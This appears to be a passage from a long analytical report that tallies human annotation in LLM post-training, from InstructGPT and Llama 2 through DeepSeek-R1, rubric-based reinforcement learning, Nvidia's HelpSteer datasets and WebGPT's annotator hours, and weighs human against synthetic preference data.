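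Two features of the design favor synthetic data. First, Banerjee and colleagues modeled the synthetic conversations on Anthropic's dataset, including its typical length, and then tested the chatbots on prompts from that dataset. The synthetic conversations average 180 tokens, against 1,052 for the HelpSteer3 examples, so a model trained on HelpSteer3 learned a style further from the reference answers. Second, a model judged which chatbot's answer was better. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, close to the 80% agreement between the two researchers, but the sample is small.

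The assumed price favors human data. Nvidia kept three judgments for each HelpSteer3 comparison, so at $1.30 per judgment, each comparison would cost $3.90 and $13,000 would buy only about 3,300. The researchers found the same overall pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but that range is well below the $5.64 estimate for Llama 2. At a higher price, human data would need an even larger budget to catch up.

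The study also covers only small models, a light form of fine-tuning, and synthetic conversations from an 8-billion-parameter model. A stronger generator might raise the best performance synthetic data can reach, or reach the same performance at a different cost, and larger chatbots might respond differently to both synthetic and human data. The evidence best supports a narrow conclusion: a team training a small model for everyday chat with a few hundred dollars will probably do better with synthetic preferences, while a team with more than $10,000 should check the quality of a human dataset before using it.

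### The human labels behind a model judge

Both Tülu 3 and the fixed-budget study are open to the objection that a model judge's labels depend partly on the human preference data its developer trained it on. OpenAI, for example, collected human comparisons for GPT-4 but did not disclose how many. GPT-4o's judgments of Tülu 3's response pairs may reflect similar data, although Lambert and colleagues list no human labels for those pairs.

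In the fixed-budget study, Banerjee and colleagues generated their synthetic conversations with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model, which had trained on the 939,344 examples described above, including the answers from No Robots, OpenAssistant and Aya. The one-cent price covers running the models but not the work of creating them.

The objection matters less to someone deciding what to buy, because another developer has already paid for the earlier work. It matters much more for a count of human annotations, since a recipe can report almost no new human labels while depending on a judge that needed many. Still, the judge's skill may not come mainly from those labels. If the LIMA hypothesis is right, a model learns most of what it needs to recognize a good answer from human writing in pretraining, and preference data only adjusts how it applies that knowledge. Neither study separates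 the two influences, which would require comparing judges that differ only in how much human preference data they were trained on.

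## 2025 and 2026: what reports on reasoning and agent models count

The Tülu team replaced human judges with GPT-4o, but choosing the better response still depended on a model's judgment. For many tasks, a program can check the response instead, for example by testing whether a math answer is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests. In 2025 and 2026, developers built much more of their post-training on such tasks, both for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and for agent models, which complete jobs in many steps with tools such as a web browser.

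This training needs few comparisons and relies instead on problems with known answers, tests for code, lists of criteria for judging longer answers, and software environments for agents to work in. People make many of these, but the totals for InstructGPT and Llama 2 include none of them. A developer that reports fewer comparisons than Meta did for Llama 2 may have moved human work to making these materials rather than cut it.

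### How a problem replaces a comparison

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's version of the method. DeepSeek trained a new model, R1-Zero, from the pretrained version of its DeepSeek-V3 model, without using demonstrations. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave an answer a reward of 1 if the final result matched the reference and 0 if it didn't, and a second rule rewarded the right format.

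The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each answer against the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the format rule, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

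A problem is therefore useful only while the model solves it on some attempts but not all. Like comparisons, problems go out of date, in this case as the model improves. A developer with 100,000 problems may have far fewer that are still useful.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That makes about 5.3 million answers, and a program computed the reward for each one. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

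### The 88,000 problems behind R1

DeepSeek then used the same kind of training as one part of building R1, the model it meant people to use. It describes five kinds of checkable problem:

| Kind of problem | Problems | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Math exams and competitions | 26,000 | The final number, expression or equation |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Whether the code passes hidden tests |
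| Bugs from real GitHub projects | 8,000 | Whether the fixed code passes the tests |
| Multiple-choice science | 22,000 | The chosen option |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | The chosen option or number |
| Total | 88,000 | |

DeepSeek's summary table omits the 8,000 bugs, which lowers the total from 88,000 to 80,000. Neither total fits the training schedule for R1-Zero. DeepSeek reports 1.6 passes through the data, covering 332,800 questions (10,400 × 32), which implies a set of 208,000. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the one DeepSeek describes, so 88,000 is best read as the size of one documented collection.

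Most of these problems seem to come from existing exams, contests and code repositories, and a program generated some of the logic puzzles. The existing problems are reused human work, like the StackExchange votes in Llama 2's reward data. People wrote the exam questions and worked out the answers for other purposes before DeepSeek used them.

DeepSeek collected 5,151 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. Neither site publishes its original tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated new test cases. The team ran correct submissions against those cases to remove faulty cases, and kept the ones that caught mistakes in incorrect submissions. A count of 7,655 problems leaves out these submissions, although the tests would have been unreliable without them.

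DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct. Its problem count therefore depends more on what a program can check than on what people have written.

### Where people still worked on R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To fix this, DeepSeek prepared "cold-start" data. It gathered thousands of reasoning prompts, had R1-Zero answer them, and kept the readable answers with correct results. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model imitated their rewrites to produce more, and people checked its output.

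DeepSeek doesn't report how many annotators, rewrites or checks there were. Its author list names two people as leads of data labeling for the entire project, so the work was large enough to need managers.

DeepSeek gives an exact count of 804,745 examples for a later SFT stage. The largest groups are math (395,285), code (211,129) and general requests (177,812). These are mostly answers that the model wrote and a rule or another model checked. DeepSeek sampled several answers per problem and kept the correct ones, which helps explain why there are so many more math examples than the 26,000 math problems in the earlier collection. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 7,000 times as much text as people wrote as answers for InstructGPT.

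The general requests are harder to classify. DeepSeek reused part of the SFT data from DeepSeek-V3, added model-written reasoning, and had annotators "meticulously verify the accuracy of the outputs". It is unclear from this wording how many of the 177,812 examples they checked.

DeepSeek's preference data is easier to classify, because no person chose between the responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, varying their order, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. That took at least 264,000 model judgments. The safety data consists of 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe", but DeepSeek doesn't specify whether people or models marked them. If people did, this would be by far the largest human contribution to R1.

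DeepSeek also published scores for each stage of training:

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checkable problems only | 77.9% | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on the cold-start data | 59.0% | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Checkable problems | 74.0% | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on 804,745 examples | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| R1 | Checkable problems and reward models | 79.8% | 92.3 |

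A few thousand cold-start examples produced a better chat score than R1-Zero's 5.3 million automatically scored answers. This fits the LIMA result that a small number of carefully chosen examples can set a model's tone. The math score was much lower, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset.

The last stage used preferences from a model and raised the Arena Hard chat score by almost 17 points. That gain probably overstates the improvement. Arena Hard also uses a model as its judge, and DeepSeek had copied the benchmark's judging instructions when it asked DeepSeek-V3 to label the 66,000 pairs, so the reward model learned a standard close to the benchmark's own.

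DeepSeek concludes that hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers, and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation. Its results support this for math and code. For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, it still used people to create supervised data. It also limited training with the reward models to the final 400 steps, to avoid overtraining against them.

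### From reward models to a model that judges itself

DeepSeek dropped those reward models in its next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks without checkable answers, DeepSeek wrote or collected rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer, and had the model in training judge responses itself. Reinforcement learning improved its judging and its writing at the same time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 also uses a reward model that writes out its reasoning, but that reward model is separate from the model in training.

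DeepSeek says that the older approach "necessitates extensive human annotation" and claims better results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but it doesn't give a number. "Minimal" could mean 500 labels or 50,000, since either would be small beside Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons. The same report does give the amount of pretraining text, which was 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger.

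Training a model on specialist models' predictions also makes any future count harder to interpret. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, for areas such as math and coding, and then trained a single final model to match their predictions on the final model's own answers. As with Nemotron 3.5, human labels could influence the final model through a specialist without appearing in any count of the final model's last-stage data.

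### Four ways to count a rubric

Rubrics bring back human judgment in a new form. Instead of choosing between two answers, an expert writes down in advance what a good answer must contain, and a model checks each answer against the list. The usual reward is a weighted average:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here v is how well the answer meets a criterion, from 0 to 1, and w is that criterion's weight. If a travel plan fully meets a budget criterion with weight 3 and half meets a criterion about train times with weight 1, it scores (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

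A developer can report the number of prompts with rubrics, the number of criteria, the number of people who wrote them, or the number of scores the judge produced. These counts can differ greatly. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based scoring, includes a small training experiment on 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, or about 3,000 criteria in total. Training used 80% of the prompts, and the model wrote eight answers to each one in every pass. Over five passes, a judge model made about 95,000 checks of an answer against a criterion, at a total cost of about $12.

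The figure of 3,000 is the fairest measure of human work, although "curated" may mean that experts selected or edited some criteria they didn't write. The experiment provides little evidence of how useful those criteria are. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass and then fell, and the researchers used only 81 held-out prompts to pick the best of ten versions.

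*ARISE-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents, reports the number of people who wrote its rubrics. There were six in-house experts, three for travel planning and three for research and academic writing. Each criterion had to be a single claim that a judge could check independently, with an explicit condition for passing. The experts were colleagues who received no extra pay, so their work would not appear in a budget for outside annotation.

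People can also check rubrics that a model has written. *RUBAS* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to write rubrics for training agents to behave safely, and compares them with a human-revised version on 200 training examples. The two differed by an average of 0.115, about the same as the 0.120 variation between GPT-5.1's own repeated attempts. This agreement is encouraging, but some of it is automatic if people started from GPT-5.1's drafts. The human-revised version was generally stricter, so the unrevised rubrics would probably let some weak answers through.

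### Turning comparisons into rubrics

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that experts can't write a separate rubric for every training question because the cost keeps growing. They propose collecting ordinary comparisons once and using them to train a model that writes rubrics.

Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports on more than 5,000 questions and chose the better report in each pair. At least three experts judged every pair, for a total of at least 15,000 judgments, or more than 900 per expert on average. Each judgment required reading two long reports. The total excludes the work of human reviewers who helped remove weak reports beforehand.

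The rubric-writing model then trained with GRPO. It earned +1 when its rubric scored the experts' preferred report higher, and −1 otherwise. A second model rated each rubric's quality, and badly formatted rubrics lost a point. On held-out pairs, scores from its rubrics matched the experts' preferences more reliably than scores from generic rubrics or from rubrics written by a model without this training.

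The number of rubrics then doesn't indicate human effort, because the model can easily write one for any new question. The relevant measure is still the number of human comparisons, as it was for Llama 2, but comparing two research reports takes far longer than comparing two chat responses.

It is unclear how many large developers work this way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as model families trained with similar criteria, but describes such practices as "often only partially documented". GLM-5's developers judge chat and role-play on qualities such as creativity, coherence and consistency over long conversations. A few general qualities like these could be used for millions of prompts, whereas the criteria in *Autorubric*'s experiment are specific to individual prompts.

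### Tasks, environments and runs

An environment is the software an agent acts in, such as a copy of a code repository with its tools installed. A task is a job to do in that environment, with some way to check the result. The 8,000 GitHub bugs in R1's training data are simple tasks of this kind, each with a description of the problem, a faulty version of the code and a set of tests.

In these reports too, a large total may reflect very little human work. A developer who prepares 50 code repositories, writes 20 tasks for each, and lets the model try every task 16 times could report 50 environments, 1,000 tasks or 16,000 runs. People have to prepare the repositories and write the tasks, but extra runs need only more computing.

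For V4, DeepSeek reports that one cluster of its system for training and testing agents manages "hundreds of thousands of concurrent sandbox instances", which are isolated spaces where an agent can run code safely. Many of them could be copies of the same environment, so the figure measures computing capacity, not how many tasks people wrote.

### Human items in reports from 2025 and 2026

Academic teams tend to count their experts' work more carefully than DeepSeek does, partly because the data is often their main result. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count, covering experts who wrote and judged answers about Islamic ethics and law. The table lists its figures beside the others.

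| Report | Date | Human item | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | Reasoning that annotators rewrote | none given |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | Model outputs that annotators checked | none given |
| *Autorubric* | March 2026 | Criteria that experts curated | About 3,000, for 402 prompts |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | "Diverse human annotations" | none given |
| *RUBAS* | June 2026 | Training examples with rubrics that people revised | 200 |
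| Lv and colleagues | 2026 | Pairs of research reports that experts compared | Over 5,000, with at least 3 judgments each |
| *ARISE-RL* | September 2026 | Experts who wrote rubrics | 6 |
| Sencar and colleagues | September 2026 | Answers that experts wrote, edited or approved | 2,782 |
| Sencar and colleagues | September 2026 | Preference pairs from experts' ratings | 5,386 |

The numbers can't be added up, because the last column mixes criteria, examples, pairs, people and answers.

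### 2,782 expert answers in a run of three million

Sencar and colleagues, who work mainly at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, started with a version of Gemma 3 4B, Google's small open-weight model, that had been further pretrained on 50 billion tokens of Arabic and English. For post-training, they used the published recipe for Fanar 2.0, a family of Arabic AI models, and added their own data.

Seven experts in fields such as ethics and Islamic law spent about a year on that data, working in three teams. An expert typed in a question, read answers from three models side by side, and marked each "great", "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If at least one answer was unacceptable, the team kept the question and prepared a better answer. Otherwise it discarded the question, so the published counts omit every question that the models handled well.

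The SFT data has 2,782 answers to 2,546 different questions. The experts approved 543 model answers without changes and wrote or edited the other 2,239, about 320 each over the year. They also rated the models' answers and reviewed one another's work during that year.

The preference data needed no separate annotation. A program paired each unacceptable answer with an accepted answer to the same question. This produced 5,386 pairs from 2,243 questions, an average of 2.4 per question.

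The training runs were much larger, at 3,007,676 SFT examples and 195,123 preference pairs. The share of expert data depends on what counts as human:

| What counts as human | Number | Size of the run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SFT answers from the experts | 2,782 | 3,007,676 examples | 0.09% |
| Only answers the experts wrote or edited | 2,239 | 3,007,676 examples | 0.07% |
| All preference pairs from the experts | 5,386 | 195,123 pairs | 2.8% |
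| Only pairs in which an expert wrote the preferred answer | 4,899 | 195,123 pairs | 2.5% |

Dividing the 2,243 questions by the 195,123 pairs would give 1.1%, but questions and pairs are different units. The main text also gives a slightly lower SFT total, about 2.94 million, but the share is still 0.09%. A language model translated the finished data so that every example exists in both Arabic and English. If the runs included both versions without counting them separately, all four shares would double.

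These shares cover only new expert data. The human share of the whole run may be higher, because people probably wrote some of the other three million SFT examples, which Sencar and colleagues don't break down by author.

### The blind comparison

To test whether such a small share made a difference, the team trained three versions of the model. The baseline had none of the new data, the second had the new SFT answers, and the third had the SFT answers and the preference pairs. The three team leaders each wrote 50 new questions, and each judged the answers to all 150 without knowing which model had written them. This gave about 450 judgments per comparison.

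| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs. new SFT data | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline vs. new SFT and preference data | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| New SFT data vs. new SFT and preference data | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The new SFT data clearly helped. The model saw each of the 2,782 answers only once, among three million other examples, but the judges still preferred its answers to the baseline's more than three times as often as the reverse. The model's scores on standard Arabic and English tests barely changed, so it lost little general ability. Human data can evidently change how a model handles a narrow subject even when it is a negligible part of the total.

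Several things weaken this result. The judges had led the teams that created the data, so they may have been rewarding a style of answer they had taught the model. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although each judge preferred the new model overall. The new model won 80% of judgments on one team's questions but only 33% on another's, where its lead over the baseline was too small to rule out chance.

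The new model's answers were also longer, averaging 340 words to the baseline's 152, and longer answers tended to win. Sencar and colleagues point out that their experts wanted fuller explanations, so some of the extra length is intended. But the comparison can't separate better reasoning from a preference for longer answers.

The preference data produced a smaller and inconclusive gain. The third model beat the second by 28.0% to 20.9%, but after the team took a majority vote of the three judgments on each question, the p-value was 0.166. If the preference data made no difference, a lead at least this large would appear about one time in six. The judges' agreement on this comparison was 0.04, barely above chance. Against the baseline, the third model won slightly less often than the second and had more cases in which both answers failed.

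One likely reason is that the preference pairs contained little new material. Every question in them also appears in the SFT data, and an expert wrote the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs. The model had therefore already trained on many of the preferred answers, and the pairs mainly added examples of what to avoid. Adding the 2,782 answers to the 5,386 pairs and reporting 8,168 human annotations would count much of the experts' writing two or three times.

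## What the counts show about growth in human data volume

The largest published totals of human preference data rose from 60,000 in 2019 to "over 10M" in 2024, but the unit changed with almost every new total. Measuring growth requires converting the totals to a shared unit, and each conversion involves some guesswork.

The table keeps each report's own unit and adds a last column to make the rows comparable. That column counts a response once for every person who judged it, so a choice between two responses adds two and a ranking of nine adds nine.

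| Date | Project | Answers people wrote | Preference data, in the report's own unit | Responses people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, Reddit summaries | none | 60,000 choices of the best of four | 240,000 |
| 2020 | OpenAI, Reddit summaries | none new | 64,832 comparisons | 129,664 |
| 2022 | InstructGPT (training data) | 12,725 | 33,207 ranked prompts | 132,828 to 298,863 |
| 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | none given | about 160,000 comparisons | about 320,000 |
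| 2023 | Llama 2 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons | 2,836,182 |
| 2023 | HelpSteer | none given | 37,120 rated responses | 37,120 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | no separate count | "over 10M human-annotated examples" | about 20 million, if each example is a comparison |
| 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | 10,000 | 10,681 pairs, each scored by three people | 64,086 |
| 2025 | HelpSteer3 | 14,461 edits | 40,476 pairs, each judged by three people | 242,856 |
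| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | none given | none from people | none |

The last column shows little growth before 2023. OpenAI's labelers read more summaries in 2019 than in 2020, because each question in 2019 showed them four, and InstructGPT's total probably falls between those two years' totals. Anthropic's total is somewhat higher. Llama 2's is almost nine times Anthropic's, the first clear jump in the series.

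### From InstructGPT to Llama 2

Dividing Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons by InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts gives a ratio of 42.7. This exaggerates the growth because it counts ranking up to nine responses as the same amount of work as choosing between two. Dividing by the number of pairs derived from InstructGPT's rankings understates the growth. The table shows both ratios and two that fall between them.

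| What is counted | InstructGPT | Llama 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked prompts against comparisons | 33,207 | 1,418,091 | 43 times |
| Responses people read | 132,828 to 298,863 | 2,836,182 | 9 to 21 times |
| Choices (a ranking of nine takes eight) | 99,621 to 265,656 | 1,418,091 | 5 to 14 times |
| Derived pairs against comparisons | 199,242 to 1,195,452 | 1,418,091 | 1.2 to 7 times |

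The number of responses people read probably tracks human effort most closely, since an annotator must read each response before judging it. If InstructGPT's labelers ranked an average of five to seven responses per prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues' description suggests, the growth narrows to 12 to 17 times.

The Llama 2 total also appears to include the 1,000 examples that Touvron and colleagues held out from each weekly batch for testing, while InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts exclude the 17,887 that OpenAI kept for validation. Counting all 51,094 InstructGPT prompts lowers the growth to between 8 and 11 times, so people read about ten times as many responses for Llama 2 as for InstructGPT.

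Even this ratio is not exact, because the two groups of annotators did different work on each response. InstructGPT's labelers also scored every response and answered up to eleven yes-or-no questions about it, which makes the growth in effort smaller. On the other hand, Llama 2's annotators wrote their own prompts, while customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the responses InstructGPT's labelers ranked. Llama 2's responses were probably longer too, though nobody has published the length of the model responses InstructGPT's labelers ranked. Llama 2's averaged 234 tokens, while the answers InstructGPT's contractors wrote to customer prompts averaged 88.

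The number of demonstrations grew much less. Llama 2 reports 27,540, which is 2.2 times InstructGPT's 12,725, or 1.9 times if we include InstructGPT's 1,653 validation items. The number of demonstrations people actually wrote probably grew more than this, because InstructGPT's total counts some templates several times.

This series ends at Llama 2 because Meta's later documents don't separate human-written answers from other data. The 2.2 figure therefore can't be used to estimate a total for Llama 3.

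### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

Meta's count of human annotations grew at least about sevenfold from Llama 2 to Llama 3, if the unit stayed the same. The Llama 2 model card gives "over one million" examples and the Llama 3 card gives "over 10M", which seems to show a tenfold rise. But the Llama 2 figure was rounded down from about 1.45 million, which makes the ratio 6.9. Dividing by Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons instead gives 7.05. Both ratios are lower bounds because "over 10M" is a minimum.

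Sevenfold growth is still the most plausible figure, but the growth would be 3.5 times if a Llama 3 example is a single response and 28 times if it is a whole conversation with four judged turns.

Meta could also have reached a total seven times as large without collecting data faster than it did at the end of Llama 2. Llama 2's last weekly batch had 249,356 comparisons. At that pace, annotators would have produced another 9.7 million in the roughly 39 weeks between July 2023, when Meta finished training Llama 2, and the release of Llama 3 on April 18, 2024. Adding the Llama 2 data gives 11.1 million, which also fits "over 10M".

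If the 10 million includes the Llama 2 comparisons, Meta averaged about 220,000 new ones a week. That is 2.2 times the average over Llama 2's 14 weeks, but slightly less than in the last of those weeks. Meta may well have collected faster at some times and paused at others. The totals are equally consistent with Meta building up a large annotation workforce in the first half of 2023 and then keeping it busy, and with Meta continuing to expand it.

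The 10 million may also leave out some comparisons that people made. For Llama 3.1, Meta discarded comparisons in which the two responses were rated nearly equal, while the Llama 2 total includes them. If the card counts only the examples Meta kept, people made more judgments than it reports.

### How much text a judgment involves

The average training example grew from 798.5 tokens for Llama 2 to 1,041.6 for Llama 3.1, an increase of 30%. The amount annotators read grew by less, because each example repeats earlier dialogue that they have already read.

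A more useful measure is the new text at each judgment, which is one prompt and two responses. The table gives this for the four collections that use comparisons. The first three sets of lengths come from Touvron and colleagues' table of preference data, and the last comes from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1.

| Collection | Comparisons | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per response | New text per comparison | Total text |
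|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | 336 | 35 | 406 | 26 million |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 166,353 | 17 | 77 | 172 | 29 million |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 1,418,091 | 31 | 234 | 500 | 708 million |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 10 million, if each example is a comparison | 45 | 284 | 613 | 6.1 billion |

Anthropic's collection had over two and a half times as many comparisons as OpenAI's but barely more text, because each of OpenAI's summary comparisons included a long Reddit post. From Anthropic to Llama 2, the amount of text grew about 25 times, while the number of comparisons grew 8.5 times. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the text grew 8.6 times, slightly more than the sevenfold rise in comparisons.

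Most of the increase in example length at Meta happened while it was still collecting data for Llama 2. Examples averaged 547 tokens in the first batch and 1,008 in the last, which is 3% below the Llama 3.1 average. Meta deliberately collected more multi-turn dialogues as the project went on.

These totals are rough. Meta's average for summaries covers a larger public release than the 64,832 comparisons in the table. The Llama 3 row combines the April model card's count with lengths from the July models. Using July figures is reasonable for the length of a comparison but wouldn't be for the number of comparisons. Llama 3's newer tokenizer usually fits more text into each token, so the number of words probably grew somewhat more than the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1, Meta also let annotators improve the preferred response after choosing it, by editing it or giving the model feedback, and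 the token totals don't include that work.

### What published estimates of the trend rest on

Few people have published estimates of how fast human data is growing, and the most specific one measures cost rather than volume. In the blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up revenue estimates for data-labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox. They found that labeling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while the computing costs of training leading models grew by a factor of 1.3.

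The factor of 88 is hard to reconcile with Scale AI's 2024 revenue, which the same post puts at about $870 million. If the 2024 total includes that revenue, an 88-fold rise would put the whole group's 2023 revenue at around $10 million, which is implausibly low given that Scale AI was already labeling data for OpenAI in 2019. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the growth to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and they don't expect such rates to continue. The factor of 88 probably reflects Mercor's growth more than the industry's.

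Spending can also rise because prices rise, even if the number of annotations doesn't. In their case studies, Zhu and Kang assume that one expert-made training item costs about $100, roughly 18 times the $5.64 per comparison implied by Lambert's estimate for Llama 2. If the price of a typical item had risen that much, 88 times the spending would buy only about five times as many items. Both prices are guesses, but they show that revenue can grow much faster than the number of annotations.

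The post gives two item counts, roughly 140,000 samples used for reinforcement learning on MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, and 600 annotations for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Zhu and Kang calculate that the MiniMax-M1 samples would have cost $14 million if people had labeled every one. They don't claim that people did, so the 140,000 samples don't belong in the human totals above.

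In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* (September 2024), Lambert wrote that RLHF was growing because more labs were using it and using it more heavily, while synthetic data was also becoming more common and people were playing a smaller part. He gave Llama 3 as an example of both trends but didn't estimate their size. He thought synthetic data would eventually reduce the market for human data, though he didn't know when. The post appeared five months after Llama 3's "over 10M", and nobody has since published a total of that size that could settle the question.

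### Did human volume keep growing at large developers?

The evidence for growth is strongest at Meta, where the total rose at least sevenfold between two releases if the unit stayed the same. Nvidia's datasets also grew, and their counts are easier to check because anyone can download the data. If each annotator's judgment is counted separately, Nvidia kept 37,120 judgments in HelpSteer (2023), 64,086 in HelpSteer2 and 242,856 in HelpSteer3's comparisons (2025), a 6.5-fold increase overall. These figures exclude HelpSteer3's written comments, of which there are about 245,000.

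But Nvidia's growth started from a low base. Its 2025 total is about a twelfth of Llama 2's, and in 2024 Llama 3's annotators read roughly 300 times as many responses as the people who scored HelpSteer2, assuming Llama 3's examples are comparisons. The difference between Nvidia and Meta in 2024 was far greater than the growth at either company, so the trend at one company is a poor guide to how much human data others bought.

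The comparison between InstructGPT and Llama 2 has the same weakness, since OpenAI made the first and Meta made the second. InstructGPT was an early research project with about 40 contractors, while Llama 2 was Meta's attempt to match chatbots already on the market, including ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two but published no count for it. If OpenAI had already collected a million comparisons by the time of Llama 2, some of the tenfold growth between the published totals would reflect Meta catching up, and the leading developers' use of human data would have grown earlier than the table suggests.

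The counts support a rise at Meta from 2023 to 2024 and a smaller rise at Nvidia up to 2025, but they can't be used to estimate a growth rate for the whole field. A single series running from OpenAI to Meta to Nvidia would show a steep climb and then a collapse, but only because the numbers come from different companies.

### Did synthetic data replace people?

Synthetic data made up most of the training examples for Nemotron-4 340B, Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1. But the share of human data can fall while its volume rises. Suppose a developer trains on 1 million human and 1 million synthetic examples one year, then on 3 million human and 97 million synthetic ones the next. The human share drops from 50% to 3%, even though the number of human examples triples. Nvidia's record partly fits this pattern. After building a model mostly on synthetic data, it kept nearly four times as many human judgments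 for HelpSteer3 as it had for HelpSteer2.

No developer covered here has published a large human total and then a smaller one for a later model doing the same job, which is what it would take to show that human annotations are being replaced. DeepSeek comes closest by describing V4's human annotations as "minimal", but it gave no number for V4 or for earlier models. Tülu 3 doesn't show a fall either, because the Allen Institute couldn't afford to buy comparisons on a large scale in the first place.

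Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many teams new to RLHF therefore skip human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models. They do this to avoid the cost of building a dataset from scratch, so their choice is weak evidence of whether companies with an annotation workforce have reduced that workforce.

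The evidence that models have replaced human annotators is stronger for written answers than for judgments. Llama 2's annotators wrote 27,540 answers, while Nvidia reported smaller counts of 10,000 human SFT items in 2024 and 14,461 edits in 2025. Meta's models wrote most of the answers for Llama 3.1. The counts come from different companies and cover different kinds of item, so they are better evidence of a change in method than of a drop in volume.

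### After 2024

Lambert also writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The disclosed counts are consistent with this. Nvidia's are the largest recent human preference datasets that a developer has released with its models, and HelpSteer3 contains about 121,000 retained choices. Meta's count of 10 million human annotations dates from April 2024.

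Extending the earlier trend doesn't give a plausible estimate of later totals. If a developer's total had kept rising sevenfold every nine months, Llama 3's 10 million would have become about 6.6 billion by October 2026. At $5.64 each, those comparisons would cost $37 billion. *Feeding the machine*, a press feature, cites rough estimates that all the labs together spend over $10 billion a year on data, though it reports that there are "no good statistics" on this. Growth must have slowed a great deal, but a developer's total could still have tripled, stayed level or fallen since 2024.

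A new total of preference judgments would also be harder to interpret than the old ones. An expert's choice between two long research reports, like those Lv and colleagues collected, counts the same as a choice between two chat replies, and writing a math problem or a grading criterion doesn't count. A developer could report half as many judgments as before while paying for more hours of human work, and readers couldn't tell without knowing how long each item was and how much time people spent on it.

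## What the counts leave out

The published counts include only the annotations that developers chose to add up. A few projects have published enough detail to estimate how much other human work the counts omit.

### Hours and pay

Few reports give the time people spent on each annotation, but OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) does. It reports 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, which took on average about 15 and 10 minutes each, respectively. Contractors therefore spent roughly 1,550 hours on demonstrations and 3,590 hours on comparisons.

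Llama 2 had 66 times as many comparisons as WebGPT, but each one probably took much less time. If annotators needed two minutes to write a prompt, read about 500 tokens and choose, the 1,418,091 comparisons would have taken about 47,300 hours, only 13 times as long as WebGPT's. Two minutes is a guess, and at five minutes the ratio would be 33.

WebGPT's count of 21,548 comparisons excludes most of the judgments that labelers entered. For each of the two answers in a comparison, labelers read the answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well they supported each claim. They then compared the answers on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. Checking the evidence made comparisons slow. Most of these steps were optional 90% of the time. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the overall verdicts, and it merged "much better" with "better".

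OpenAI paid the contractors by the hour, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. Ten came from Upwork and 46 from the data company Surge AI, but the five most productive supplied about half of the data.

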